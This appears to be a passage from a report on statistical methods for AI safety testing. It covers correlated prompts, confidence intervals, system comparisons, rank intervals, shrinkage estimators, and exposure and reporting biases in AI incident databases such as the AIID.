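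With 20 prompts, 50 samples of each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 1,000 results therefore provide about as much information as 39 independent trials. Sampling the same prompts more times would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.5 = 40. Forty different prompts sampled once each would provide as much information about prompts of this kind.

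Miller reaches the same limit in a different way. If the prompts' failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, r is one third. Compared with one sample per prompt, two samples then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

The right interval also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. Claims about safety nearly always need the latter. If the 1,000 results include 100 failures, the interval for those exact 20 prompts is about 8.7% to 11.3%, since only the randomness of the model's answers matters. For other prompts of the same kind, a Wilson interval with 39 trials runs from about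 4% to 23%. The usual calculation with n = 1,000 gives 8.3% to 12.0%, which is too wide for the exact prompts and far too narrow for others of the same kind.

Measured correlations are large enough to matter. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) found correlations of 0.26 to 0.55 between test items that share a situation, in six safety benchmarks for models that read images. Correlations between repeated samples of one prompt may differ. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models in strategic games, compared Wilson intervals with intervals that allowed for shared prompts and games. The latter were a median of 4.1 times wider for single models and 7.6 times wider for the pooled data. An interval 4.1 times wider corresponds to about one seventeenth as many independent trials. But the correction can also be small. Miller found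 that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by only 10% on another.

Kaur's 299-prompt standard looks less secure when prompts are correlated. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample size about 153. Kaur treats such figures as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors corrected for clustering were too small on small tests.

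Kaur notes that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Counting a prompt as harmful if any of several responses to it is harmful is called best-of-K scoring.

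Incident records also cluster. *The Agent Incident Registry* reports Wilson intervals alongside bootstrap intervals that keep all the records from one source website together. Even the bootstrap intervals may be too narrow, because incidents from different websites can belong to the same attack campaign.

### Comparing two systems

The difference between two failure rates can be statistically significant even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose one system fails 100 of 1,000 prompts and another fails 130 of a different 1,000. Their intervals, 8.1% to 11.9% and 10.9% to 15.1%, overlap. The variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 1.43 percentage points here. The interval for the difference is 3.0 ± 2.8 points, which runs from 0.2 to 5.8 and excludes zero.

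Two 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between the estimates exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), which is always larger than the correct threshold of 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health surveys, explains that estimates whose 95% intervals don't overlap differ significantly at the 5% level, but estimates whose intervals overlap may also differ significantly. In simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to a proper 5% test. Calculating the interval for the difference is simpler.

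If both systems answer the same prompts, an analyst can compare them more precisely by pairing the results. Prompts that both fail or both pass don't help show which system is safer. Suppose both systems fail 90 prompts, only the first fails another 10, and only the second fails another 40. The totals are still 100 and 130, but the interval for the difference shrinks to between 1.6 and 4.4 points. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates how often 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 10. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) uses it to compare two attacks on the same 520 requests.

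Small samples cause the same problem for differences between rates as for single rates. In the previous section's example, the apparently safest system failed 0 of 20 prompts and the apparently most dangerous failed 4 of 20, though both had a true rate of 10%. The textbook interval for the difference is 2.5 to 37.5 points. It wrongly excludes zero because it treats the first system's rate as known exactly. Robert Newcombe's method instead combines the two systems' Wilson intervals, giving an interval from just below zero to 42 points. Bowyer and colleagues consider this method sound but prefer a Bayesian interval, which is easier to calculate with standard software.

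### Many comparisons and uncertain ranks

Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 45 tests. If all ten were equally safe and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tests would show 2.25 false differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below about 0.11%. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, divides the 5% by 44 for the next smallest, and continues this way until a result fails. It finds at least as many real differences as Bonferroni, with the same protection against false alarms. Arawjo argues that Bonferroni is needlessly strict when all the systems answer the same items, because the comparisons are then strongly related.

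These corrections also let an analyst calculate an interval for a system's rank. In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter used simulation to estimate such intervals for institutions in health and education. The analyst draws a plausible true rate for every institution, ranks the draws, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of each institution's ranks.

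In *Inference for Ranks* (2024), Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm use pairwise comparisons to find the range in which a rank lies. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the analyst counts how many systems are reliably safer or reliably more dangerous than a given one. If three of ten are safer and two are more dangerous, the system's rank lies between 4 and 8. When they applied the method to published rankings, the countries with the best and worst school results mostly kept their places, but several well-known findings about social mobility in American neighbourhoods did not hold up.

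In the previous section, five systems failed 0 to 4 of 20 prompts and five failed 90 to 111 of 1,000. No pair differs significantly by Fisher's exact test, even without correcting for multiple comparisons, so every system's rank interval runs from 1 to 10. If the first five had the same percentages on 1,000 prompts each, first and second place would be settled even after a Bonferroni correction. The system with a 20% failure rate would be ninth or tenth, and the one with 15% would be anywhere from seventh to tenth. Arawjo's software similarly places statistically indistinguishable systems in a shared "rank band".

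A *funnel plot*, which Spiegelhalter recommended in 2005 for comparing hospitals, avoids ranking. The analyst plots each system's failure rate against its number of prompts, n, draws a line at the overall rate p and adds limits at p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). The limits narrow as n grows, forming a funnel. With an overall rate of 10%, they run from 0% to 23% at 20 prompts and from 8.1% to 11.9% at 1,000. All ten systems fall inside, so none stands out. About one system in twenty would fall outside by chance, so analysts often add a second pair of limits at 3.09 standard errors, which a system would cross by chance about once in 500 times. If results on related prompts are correlated, both pairs of limits are too narrow.

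### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Few published tests include any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 academic papers that introduced language-model benchmarks for all kinds of abilities between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kaur's preliminary review of nine of companies' own safety disclosures found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials, which outsiders need to calculate even a Wilson interval. None of the documents described how strongly the trials were related.

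*evalci* (2026), a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, uses only techniques that are decades old, so the methods themselves are not the obstacle. In early 2026 the US agency NIST sought comments on a draft guide, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. Kaur would also have companies state the unit that counts as one trial, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses.

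## Shrinkage estimators and what they do to a ranking

A confidence interval puts a range around a measured rate but leaves the rate unchanged. In a ranking by failure rate, a system that failed 4 of 20 prompts (20%) still places above one that failed 300 of 2,000 (15%). An analyst can often judge better which system is more dangerous by moving both rates toward the average of all the systems tested, and moving the 20-prompt rate much further. The adjusted rates, called *shrinkage estimates*, can reverse the order of the two systems.

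### Stein's result

The theory goes back to 1956, when Charles Stein studied how to estimate several averages at once. An analyst measures k quantities, each with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that if k is three or more, other estimates have a smaller total squared error on average, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated.

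The reason is that errors tend to push measurements apart. Let D be the sum of the true values' squared distances from some guess μ, and S the same sum for the measurements. S is larger than D, and averages D + k. An estimate that keeps only a share c of each measurement's distance from μ has an expected total squared error of c²k + (1 − c)²D. The c²k is the noise that remains, and the (1 − c)²D is the cost of squeezing out true differences. The total is smallest when c = D/(D + k), which equals 1 − k/(D + k). Nobody knows D, but S is an estimate of D + k, which suggests using 1 − k/S. The formula that James and Stein published in 1961 is almost the same:

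estimate = μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (measurement − μ)

The worse the guess, the larger S is and the less the estimates move toward the guess, so a very bad guess hardly changes them. If the guess is exactly right for every quantity, the expected total error is 2 instead of k. Analysts usually have no good guess, so they use the average of the measurements for μ. That changes k − 2 to k − 3, so the method needs at least four quantities. If the multiplier is negative, analysts set it to zero.

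Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method by predicting 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at-bats. They transformed the early averages so that each had a variance close to 1. S, the sum of the squared distances from the group's average, was about 19, so each prediction kept 1 − 15/19, or 21%, of the player's distance from that average. The method predicted .290 for Roberto Clemente, who had started the season at .400, and .239 for Max Alvis, who had started at .156.

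In the transformed units, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken ones 5.01. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. If the players had all been equally good, S would have averaged 17, so a chi-squared test would have found no evidence that they differed. An analyst relying on that test might have predicted the same average for everyone. The formula instead keeps part of each player's difference from the overall average, and it keeps a larger share when S is larger.

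Stein's theorem covers only the total error, so shrinkage can still increase the error for a single quantity. Clemente batted .346 for the rest of the season, so his shrunken estimate of .290 was a slightly worse prediction than his early average of .400. With k quantities, the expected squared error for a single one can be about k/4 times that of its own measurement. For 18 players, the worst case is 4.6 times. Efron and Morris propose limiting how far shrinkage can move each estimate from its measurement. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's prediction is .351 and the worst case falls to 1.52 times, while the method keeps 80% of the expected reduction in total squared error.

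The cap also makes some estimates worse. The largest error in the data was for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then batted .316. Full shrinkage left an error of 1.08 standard errors, and the cap raised it to 1.49. Capping improves the estimates for players who really are exceptional but worsens them for players who were only unlucky, and it's impossible to tell the two groups apart from the first 45 at-bats.

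### Versions for failure rates and incident counts

All the players had the same number of at-bats, so the formula moved them by the same proportion and their order did not change. AI systems seldom have equal amounts of data when the figures come from different tests or from incident reports. Two other models allow for unequal samples and work directly with counts.

The *beta-binomial model* is for proportions. It assumes that the true failure rates of all the systems follow a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0% to 100% with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). This curve is the *prior*, a description of how the true rates vary before the analyst looks at one system's result. If a system then fails y of n prompts, the updated distribution of its true rate, the *posterior*, is a beta distribution with parameters a + y and b + n − y. The shrinkage estimate is the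 posterior mean:

(a + y)/(a + b + n)

The shrunken estimate is the failure rate the system would have if it had also taken a + b imaginary prompts and failed a of them. Equivalently, it is a weighted average of the system's own rate, with weight n/(n + a + b), and the prior mean, with the remaining weight.

The *gamma-Poisson model* does the same for events per unit of exposure. It assumes the true rates follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β and a mean of α/β. A system with y events over an exposure of E gets an estimate of (α + y)/(β + E), so the prior is equivalent to α events over β units of exposure. Gelman and Price use this model for kidney-cancer deaths in American counties, with an average rate of 4.65 per 100,000 people and a prior equivalent to about 430,000 people. A county of 1,000 people provides almost no information about its own rate. One death there gives a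 raw rate of 100 per 100,000 but a shrunken rate of 4.87, barely above the 4.64 it would get with no deaths.

### Estimating the prior from the data

*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from the same cases the analyst wants to compare. They use the principle behind the chi-squared test, that the observed variance is the true variance plus the sampling variance.

In an invented example, 30 AI systems are each tested on 100 prompts. Their failure rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5.15 percentage points, so the variance is 26.5 squared points. Chance alone would produce a variance of 10 × 90/100, or 9. Subtracting this leaves 17.5, and dividing by 1 − 1/100 to correct for a slight overstatement of the sampling variance gives 17.7. This is the estimated variance of the true rates, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A beta distribution with parameters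 a and b and mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so a + b + 1 is 900/17.7, or about 51. The prior is therefore Beta(5, 45), which has the same weight as 50 prompts with a 10% failure rate. It implies that about 95% of such systems have true failure rates between 3% and 20%.

The calculation for events is shorter because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. If a group of chatbots with 1 million conversations each averages 4 reported harms with a variance of 8, chance accounts for 4 of that variance and true differences for the other 4. The gamma distribution's variance is its mean divided by β, so β is 1 million conversations and α is 4. Under this prior, Birch's 10 reports in 1 million conversations give an estimate of (4 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 7.0 per million, instead of 10. Alder's 30 reports in 10 million give 3.1 instead of 3. If Birch's reports describe only three events,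 its estimate becomes 3.5.

Real cases have unequal amounts of data, and software then looks for the parameters that make all the observed counts together most probable.

Either method can estimate that the true variance between systems is zero. This happens in the earlier example of ten systems tested on 20 or 1,000 prompts, because the chi-squared total was slightly below what chance would produce. Every system then gets the same estimated rate, 10%. A low total doesn't rule out real differences, so this complete tie is as unjustified as the raw ranking.

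Treating an estimated prior as if it were known ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. With the 30 systems above, the prior could plausibly be worth anything from about 25 prompts to a few hundred. A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse, because a single best estimate can miss much of the plausible range. On several benchmarks, its 95% interval for the variance between models included zero.

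### A reversal and its uncertainty

The Beta(5, 45) prior gives these estimates for four more systems:

| Failures | Raw rate | Weight on the system's own rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 29% | 12.9% |
| 300 of 2,000 | 15% | 98% | 14.9% |
| 100 of 2,000 | 5% | 98% | 5.1% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 29% | 7.1% |

After shrinkage, the system with 300 failures ranks as the most dangerous, ahead of the one that failed a fifth of its prompts. The system with 100 failures replaces the one with none as the safest, because zero failures on 20 prompts shows little, while a 5% failure rate over 2,000 prompts is strong evidence that a system is better than average.

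Efron and Morris found such a reversal in real data. Researchers had tested the blood of 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, and compared each city's infections with the number expected from its residents' ages. The top city had 29% more than expected, with a standard error of 30 points. The next had 21% more, with a standard error of 4. After shrinkage, the top city's excess fell to 3.5% and it ranked twelfth, while the second city's fell to 19% and it ranked first. Shrinkage also changed which city ranked last.

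Each of these reversals in the ranking of AI systems has a nearly three in ten chance of being wrong, even if the prior is exactly right. The posterior for the system with 4 failures in 20 prompts is Beta(9, 61), which puts its true failure rate between 6% and 22% with 95% probability. The posterior for the system with 300 failures is Beta(305, 1745), which gives a range of about 13% to 16%. In repeated random draws from the two posteriors, the 20-prompt system has the lower rate 71% of the time. The system with no failures has a 72% probability of being truly worse than the one with 100 failures.

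The reversals also depend on the prior's weight. With a prior average of 10%, both occur only if the prior is worth more than about 20 prompts. A Beta(1, 9) prior has the same average but is worth only 10 prompts, so it keeps the original order, with the first system at 16.7% and the second at 15.0%. More data on the first system could also keep that order. If it had failed 10 of 50 prompts, its estimate under the Beta(5, 45) prior would be 15.0%, just above the second system's 14.9%.

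A table of shrunken rates therefore needs rank intervals as much as a table of raw rates does. The same random draws provide them.

If every system answers the same number of prompts, shrinking their scores toward one common average narrows the gaps but can't change the order. Public leaderboards usually meet this condition, and luck inflates the leader's score on them. Xu and colleagues correct for this inflation without a prior. They resample a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, 268 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and rank the models on it. They then measure how far the winner's score on the resample exceeds its own full-benchmark score. They average this excess over thousands of resamples, scale it to the full number of tasks, and subtract the result from the first-place score. In their split-benchmark test, this cut the winners' average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

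This correction lowers the scores of the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%, but it doesn't establish which model is best. Each leader came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-placed model did in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 models in the top tier.

### Adding what is known about each system

A single prior treats all systems alike before testing. An analyst often knows more than that, such as whether a chatbot is a companion or an office assistant, and a *hierarchical model* can use this information to shrink each system toward the average for systems like it. A common form is

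log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + u

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The predictor x describes the system, for example as 1 for a companion and 0 for an assistant. The term u is the system's departure from the average for its kind, and the model assumes these departures are normally distributed around zero. The model estimates the spread of u from all the systems and shrinks u rather than the whole rate.

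If companion chatbots fail 20% of prompts on average and the prior still counts as 50 prompts, the estimate for a companion that fails 4 of 20 stays at 20%. A companion that fails none of 20 gets an estimate of 14.3%, double the earlier figure. If the system with 300 failures is an office assistant, and office assistants fail 10% of prompts on average, its estimate stays at 14.9% and the first reversal disappears.

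Evaluators have begun to use such models for AI tests. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. The software groups repeated attempts within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within AI models, and shrinks the estimates at each level. They recommend it above all for agent tests with fewer than 20 data points, where computing for a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

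In one demonstration on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, AI models attempted each task about ten times. On most tasks they either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which allows for this extra variation in success rates, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model.

Another demonstration is less convincing because Luettgau and colleagues compare one standard error with a 95% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions, and they warn that the usual standard errors are much narrower than their own intervals and could mislead. With samples this large, shrinkage changes almost nothing. The textbook 95% interval for the coding score is 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%.

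The choice of prior would matter a great deal in small samples. The prior Luettgau and colleagues use in this example assumes that subjects differ by roughly 0.1 in log-odds, while coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. Thousands of questions easily outweigh that assumption, but with 20 questions per subject it would pull the two scores close together. The researchers answer the complaint that priors are subjective by noting that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend simulating data from the prior to check whether it makes sense. Arawjo, whose software uses non-Bayesian methods, concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian ones.

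One of the framework's rules for comparing models would mislead readers of safety tests. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. The interval for 4 failures in 20, 6% to 22%, contains the interval for 300 in 2,000. But the first model's true rate could be 9 points lower than the second's or 7 points higher, because its interval is based on so little data. Two models should be called equivalent only if the interval for the difference between their rates lies within a margin too small to matter.

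Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who wrote NIST's guide to statistical models for AI evaluation, apply hierarchical models to 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, the estimated scores were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals, though the method requires more assumptions. The hierarchical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they were more consistent between attempts on word problems about tables, and their scores varied less between questions on logical fallacies. Testers can use this information to decide whether to add more questions or more attempts.

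Other studies use shrinkage without ranking anything. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analyses 20,812 simulated attacks to learn which instructions help red teams. Its model estimates a separate deviation from the average for each target system, type of risk and attack template, so that an easily broken target doesn't distort the comparison of instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of AI help for beginners in biology, fitted models with and without shrinkage across its five tasks. It compared them using cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts data it wasn't fitted to, and chose a model with shrinkage. More studies could make this comparison, because it tests whether the cases are similar enough for data on one to improve the estimates for others.

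### Incident and threat-actor data

Shrinkage would matter most for incident counts, where exposure varies widely between companies and many counts are near zero. No published study appears to have used it to compare companies or threat actors on AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" and describes existing work as mostly searching for general patterns and causes. Abraham and colleagues include exposure in their statistical models of incidents involving automated vehicles and deepfakes, but they study how each type of harm changes over time.

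The closest example to a shrinkage ranking of AI incidents is a ranking of security risks by Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP, an organisation of security practitioners, publishes a list of the main risks in software built on language models, based largely on a survey of experts. Lambros and Wilson used language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 types of risk or an out-of-scope category. They used a Bayesian model to correct each count for sorting errors, and ranked the risks in each of 16,000 random draws from that model. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, ranked first among the experts but twelfth by incidents, with a 90% interval from 4th to 18th. Most intervals spanned ten or more places.

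The methods described here could improve the correction. For one rare category, the researchers had checked only one label, and it was wrong. With a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the beta-binomial formula gives an estimate of (1 + 0)/(2 + 1), or 33% of labels right, with an interval from 3% to 78%. A prior fitted to the other categories would have used what the researchers already knew about the sorting. The counts also lack a measure of exposure, so the ranking reflects how often risks appear in public records, not how likely they are per use.

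The gamma-Poisson model needs an exposure for every case, but companies' threat reports don't include how much each threat actor used their products.

### When the cases don't belong together

Using a single prior assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that an analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate for one than for another before seeing the results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that methods which shrink every case under one estimated prior rely on this assumption, while hierarchical versions are more flexible but need more computing. A critic could fairly say that a children's companion, a coding tool and a medical chatbot are not exchangeable.

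Stein's theorem still holds when the quantities are unrelated, but the benefit can disappear. Adding an unrelated quantity to the 18 baseball players, ten standard errors from their average, raises S from 19 to about 114 and reduces the pull toward the average from 79% of each player's distance to 14%. The total error is still no worse, on average, than without shrinkage, but the players' estimates lose nearly all their improvement.

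Analysts can shrink estimates toward separate group values or individual predictions instead of one common value. Efron and Morris used shrinkage to estimate 17 error rates from a computer simulation. The raw rates had a total error of 18.9, and using 5% for all of them gave 23.4. Shrinking the rates toward 5% reduced the error to 10.2, and shrinking two groups separately reduced it only slightly more, to 9.9. Using more groups also leaves fewer cases for estimating each group's prior. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, shrink each case toward its own machine-learning prediction, by an amount that depends on how reliable the predictions are.

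### Dangerous systems with little data

A system with a true failure rate of 30% fails 6 of 20 prompts on average. Under the Beta(5, 45) prior, 6 failures give an estimate of 15.7%, about half the true rate. For a regulator, underestimating the danger of such a system is worse than overestimating that of an average one, but total squared error treats errors of the same size alike. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) makes the general point that shrinkage reduces total error but may undermine conclusions about any single task.

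Part of the reply is that such a high rate is rare under this prior, and that most systems with 6 failures in 20 have been unlucky. The regulator can also use the same posterior to find the chance that a system's true rate is above 20%. That chance is 5% for the system that failed 4 of 20 and practically zero for the one that failed 300 of 2,000. The first system therefore ranks below the second on estimated rate but above it on the chance of a rate over 20%. The estimated rate is more useful for forecasting the number of failures, and the chance of a high rate is more useful for deciding which system to test next.

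### The opposite bias

Units with small samples cluster at both ends of a raw ranking, and shrinkage can move them to the middle. Gelman and Price demonstrated this for the kidney-cancer model, using simulated death rates unrelated to county size. The average county had 80,000 people. The 10% of counties with the highest raw rates averaged 16,000 people, while the 10% with the highest shrunken rates averaged 190,000. A map of the shrunken rates would make cancer look like an urban disease. Adding predictors or geography to the model reduces this bias but generally doesn't remove it.

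If the model is right, an analyst can give large and small counties the same chance of appearing in the top tenth by repeatedly drawing a full set of plausible county rates from the posteriors and mapping each set. Features that recur on most of the maps are likely to be real. Gelman and Price admit that most audiences would find a set of conflicting maps confusing, and they know of no satisfactory map for general use.

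In AI testing, the same bias would affect developers' incentives. Under the Beta(5, 45) prior, no system tested on 20 prompts can get an estimate below 7.1%, and reaching 1% takes 450 prompts without a failure. A developer with a safe system has good reason to test more, but one that expects bad results gains by testing less, because that keeps its estimate close to the 10% average. A regulator that publishes shrunken rates would need to set a minimum number of prompts.

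### Errors that shrinkage leaves in place

All these methods correct only for random error. If conversations with Birch and Alder present different opportunities for harm, comparing their shrunken rates is as unfair as comparing their raw rates.

Shrinkage also doesn't correct for selective reporting. In the earlier example, uneven press coverage made Birch look more dangerous than Alder when the reverse was true. The gamma-Poisson estimates, 7.0 per million conversations for Birch and 3.1 for Alder, still rank them in the wrong order. With a hundred times as many conversations, the estimates would be 9.9 and 3.0. More data reduce the shrinkage, which is appropriate when chance is the only problem, but here the estimates approach the biased rates.

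## Exposure: turning incident counts into incident rates

To correct for unequal exposure and uneven reporting, an analyst has to estimate both. For most AI systems, that means combining surveys, web traffic data and company statements.

A recorded count is the product of three quantities:

recorded harms = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × probability that a harm enters the record

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both build their methods on this breakdown. Suppose again that the public record captures one in ten of Alder's harms. At 30 harms per million, its 10 million conversations lead to 300 harms and 30 reports. A year later there are 60 reports. Any of these changes would explain the doubling:

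| What changed | Conversations | Harms per million | Share recorded | Reports | Reports per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 10 million | 30 | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| More use | 20 million | 30 | 10% | 60 | 3 |
| More danger | 10 million | 60 | 10% | 60 | 6 |
| Better reporting | 10 million | 30 | 20% | 60 | 6 |
| A little of each | 12.6 million | 37.8 | 12.6% | 60 | 4.8 |

Dividing reports by conversations shows whether growth in use explains the rise. It can't distinguish a more dangerous product from better reporting, because the reported rate doubles in both cases. Reports could also rise to sixty with a safer product, if people held four times as many conversations and each was half as likely to cause an incident.

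Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry, so the probability that a harm is recorded is the product of six pass rates. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and disclose it. The report then has to be found and accepted as within the database's scope. If half of the harms that reach each step pass it, 1.6% of all harms enter the database. Raising every pass rate from 50% to 56% would almost double the count.

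### How the databases define an entry

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 657 incidents in the AIID on 5 May 2024. The database held 1,200 by 13 October 2025 and 1,460 by about May 2026. Editors added about 32 a month between the first two dates and have kept a similar pace since. These are running totals, and an entry added this year may describe a harm from years ago. For vehicle incidents, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between event and report, so a year's total keeps growing for months after the year ends.

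The OECD monitor's 9,218 incidents are also a running total. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly led to harm, and it lists hazards separately. The AIID also accepts near harms, and one of its early entries concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. In practice, though, the OECD's software also includes articles about general patterns and possible vulnerabilities, which are not single events by either database's standard.

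Human editors also face hard choices about what to count as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. The AIID treats the scandal as one incident, though nobody can say exactly when it began or ended, and an editor could have given each family its own entry. The AIID also has a single entry for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

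Some analysts compare shares of incidents instead of totals. About half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies AIID entries. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. This doesn't show that systems fail less often. If such failures stay at 60 a year while all other incidents rise from 40 to 140, the failures' share drops from 60% to 30%.

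### Tesla at the top of a list

Agarwal and Nene list the companies that most often deployed the systems in the AIID's 657 incidents. The table adds an exact 95% Poisson interval to each of their counts and leaves out 23 incidents whose deployer was unknown:

| Company | Incidents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 39 | 28 to 53 |
| Facebook | 36 | 25 to 50 |
| Google | 28 | 19 to 40 |
| Amazon | 21 | 13 to 32 |
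| OpenAI | 20 | 12 to 31 |
| Cruise | 12 | 6 to 21 |

The list has no denominator. Agarwal and Nene use it to describe what the database covers, but a reader could easily mistake it for a ranking of dangerous companies. Even without accounting for exposure, Tesla's lead over Facebook, 39 incidents to 36, is no evidence of an underlying difference. If each of the 75 incidents had been equally likely to involve either company, a split at least this uneven would occur about 82% of the time.

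Better exposure data would not fix the whole ranking, because the companies don't share a unit of exposure. Crashes should be divided by miles driven, and harms from a social network by users or posts viewed. Comparing five crashes per million miles with five wrongful account closures per million users also requires deciding how bad each harm is. It makes more sense to compare Tesla with Cruise, a robotaxi company with a far smaller fleet, because both can be measured by miles driven, and mileage data are available for some automated vehicles.

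Some companies' incidents may also be more likely to be recorded than others'. Seven submitters, including one labelled "Anonymous", supplied 70% of the AIID's incidents, and Daniel Atherton alone supplied 23%. Most of the leading news sources were American or British. With so few people searching for incidents, their interests and working hours can affect which companies appear often.

### Vehicle incidents and California's collision reports

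California offers a rare chance to check a news-based database against fuller records. Companies that test automated vehicles on its public roads must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage annually. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 vehicle incidents that the AIID recorded between July 2014 and February 2025.

In the period the two records share, which starts in January 2019, the AIID shows at most four incidents a month and California up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts is 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. Because news coverage lags behind events, the researchers also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at two months, was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

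They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once from the AIID and once from the collision reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the excess as a share of the largest excess possible: (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, though its stated dates span only 74.)

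Some of this disagreement arises because the two datasets cover different events. The AIID sample includes incidents outside California, Teslas under human supervision and a case involving the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. The AIID also has no incidents in 54% of the overlapping months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the phases for those months could not match. A comparison limited to automated vehicles in California might have shown a stronger relationship.

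The clearest evidence of a reporting problem concerns Cruise, which suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID's vehicle incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a reader of the AIID alone would have seen no sign that Cruise had stopped operating its cars.

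California's mileage data can also be used to calculate an incident rate. The AIID recorded 39 vehicle incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, when companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state. That is 1.67 incidents per million miles, with an exact Poisson interval of 1.2 to 2.3. The rate is probably too high because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. The size of this error can't be determined from the rate or its interval.

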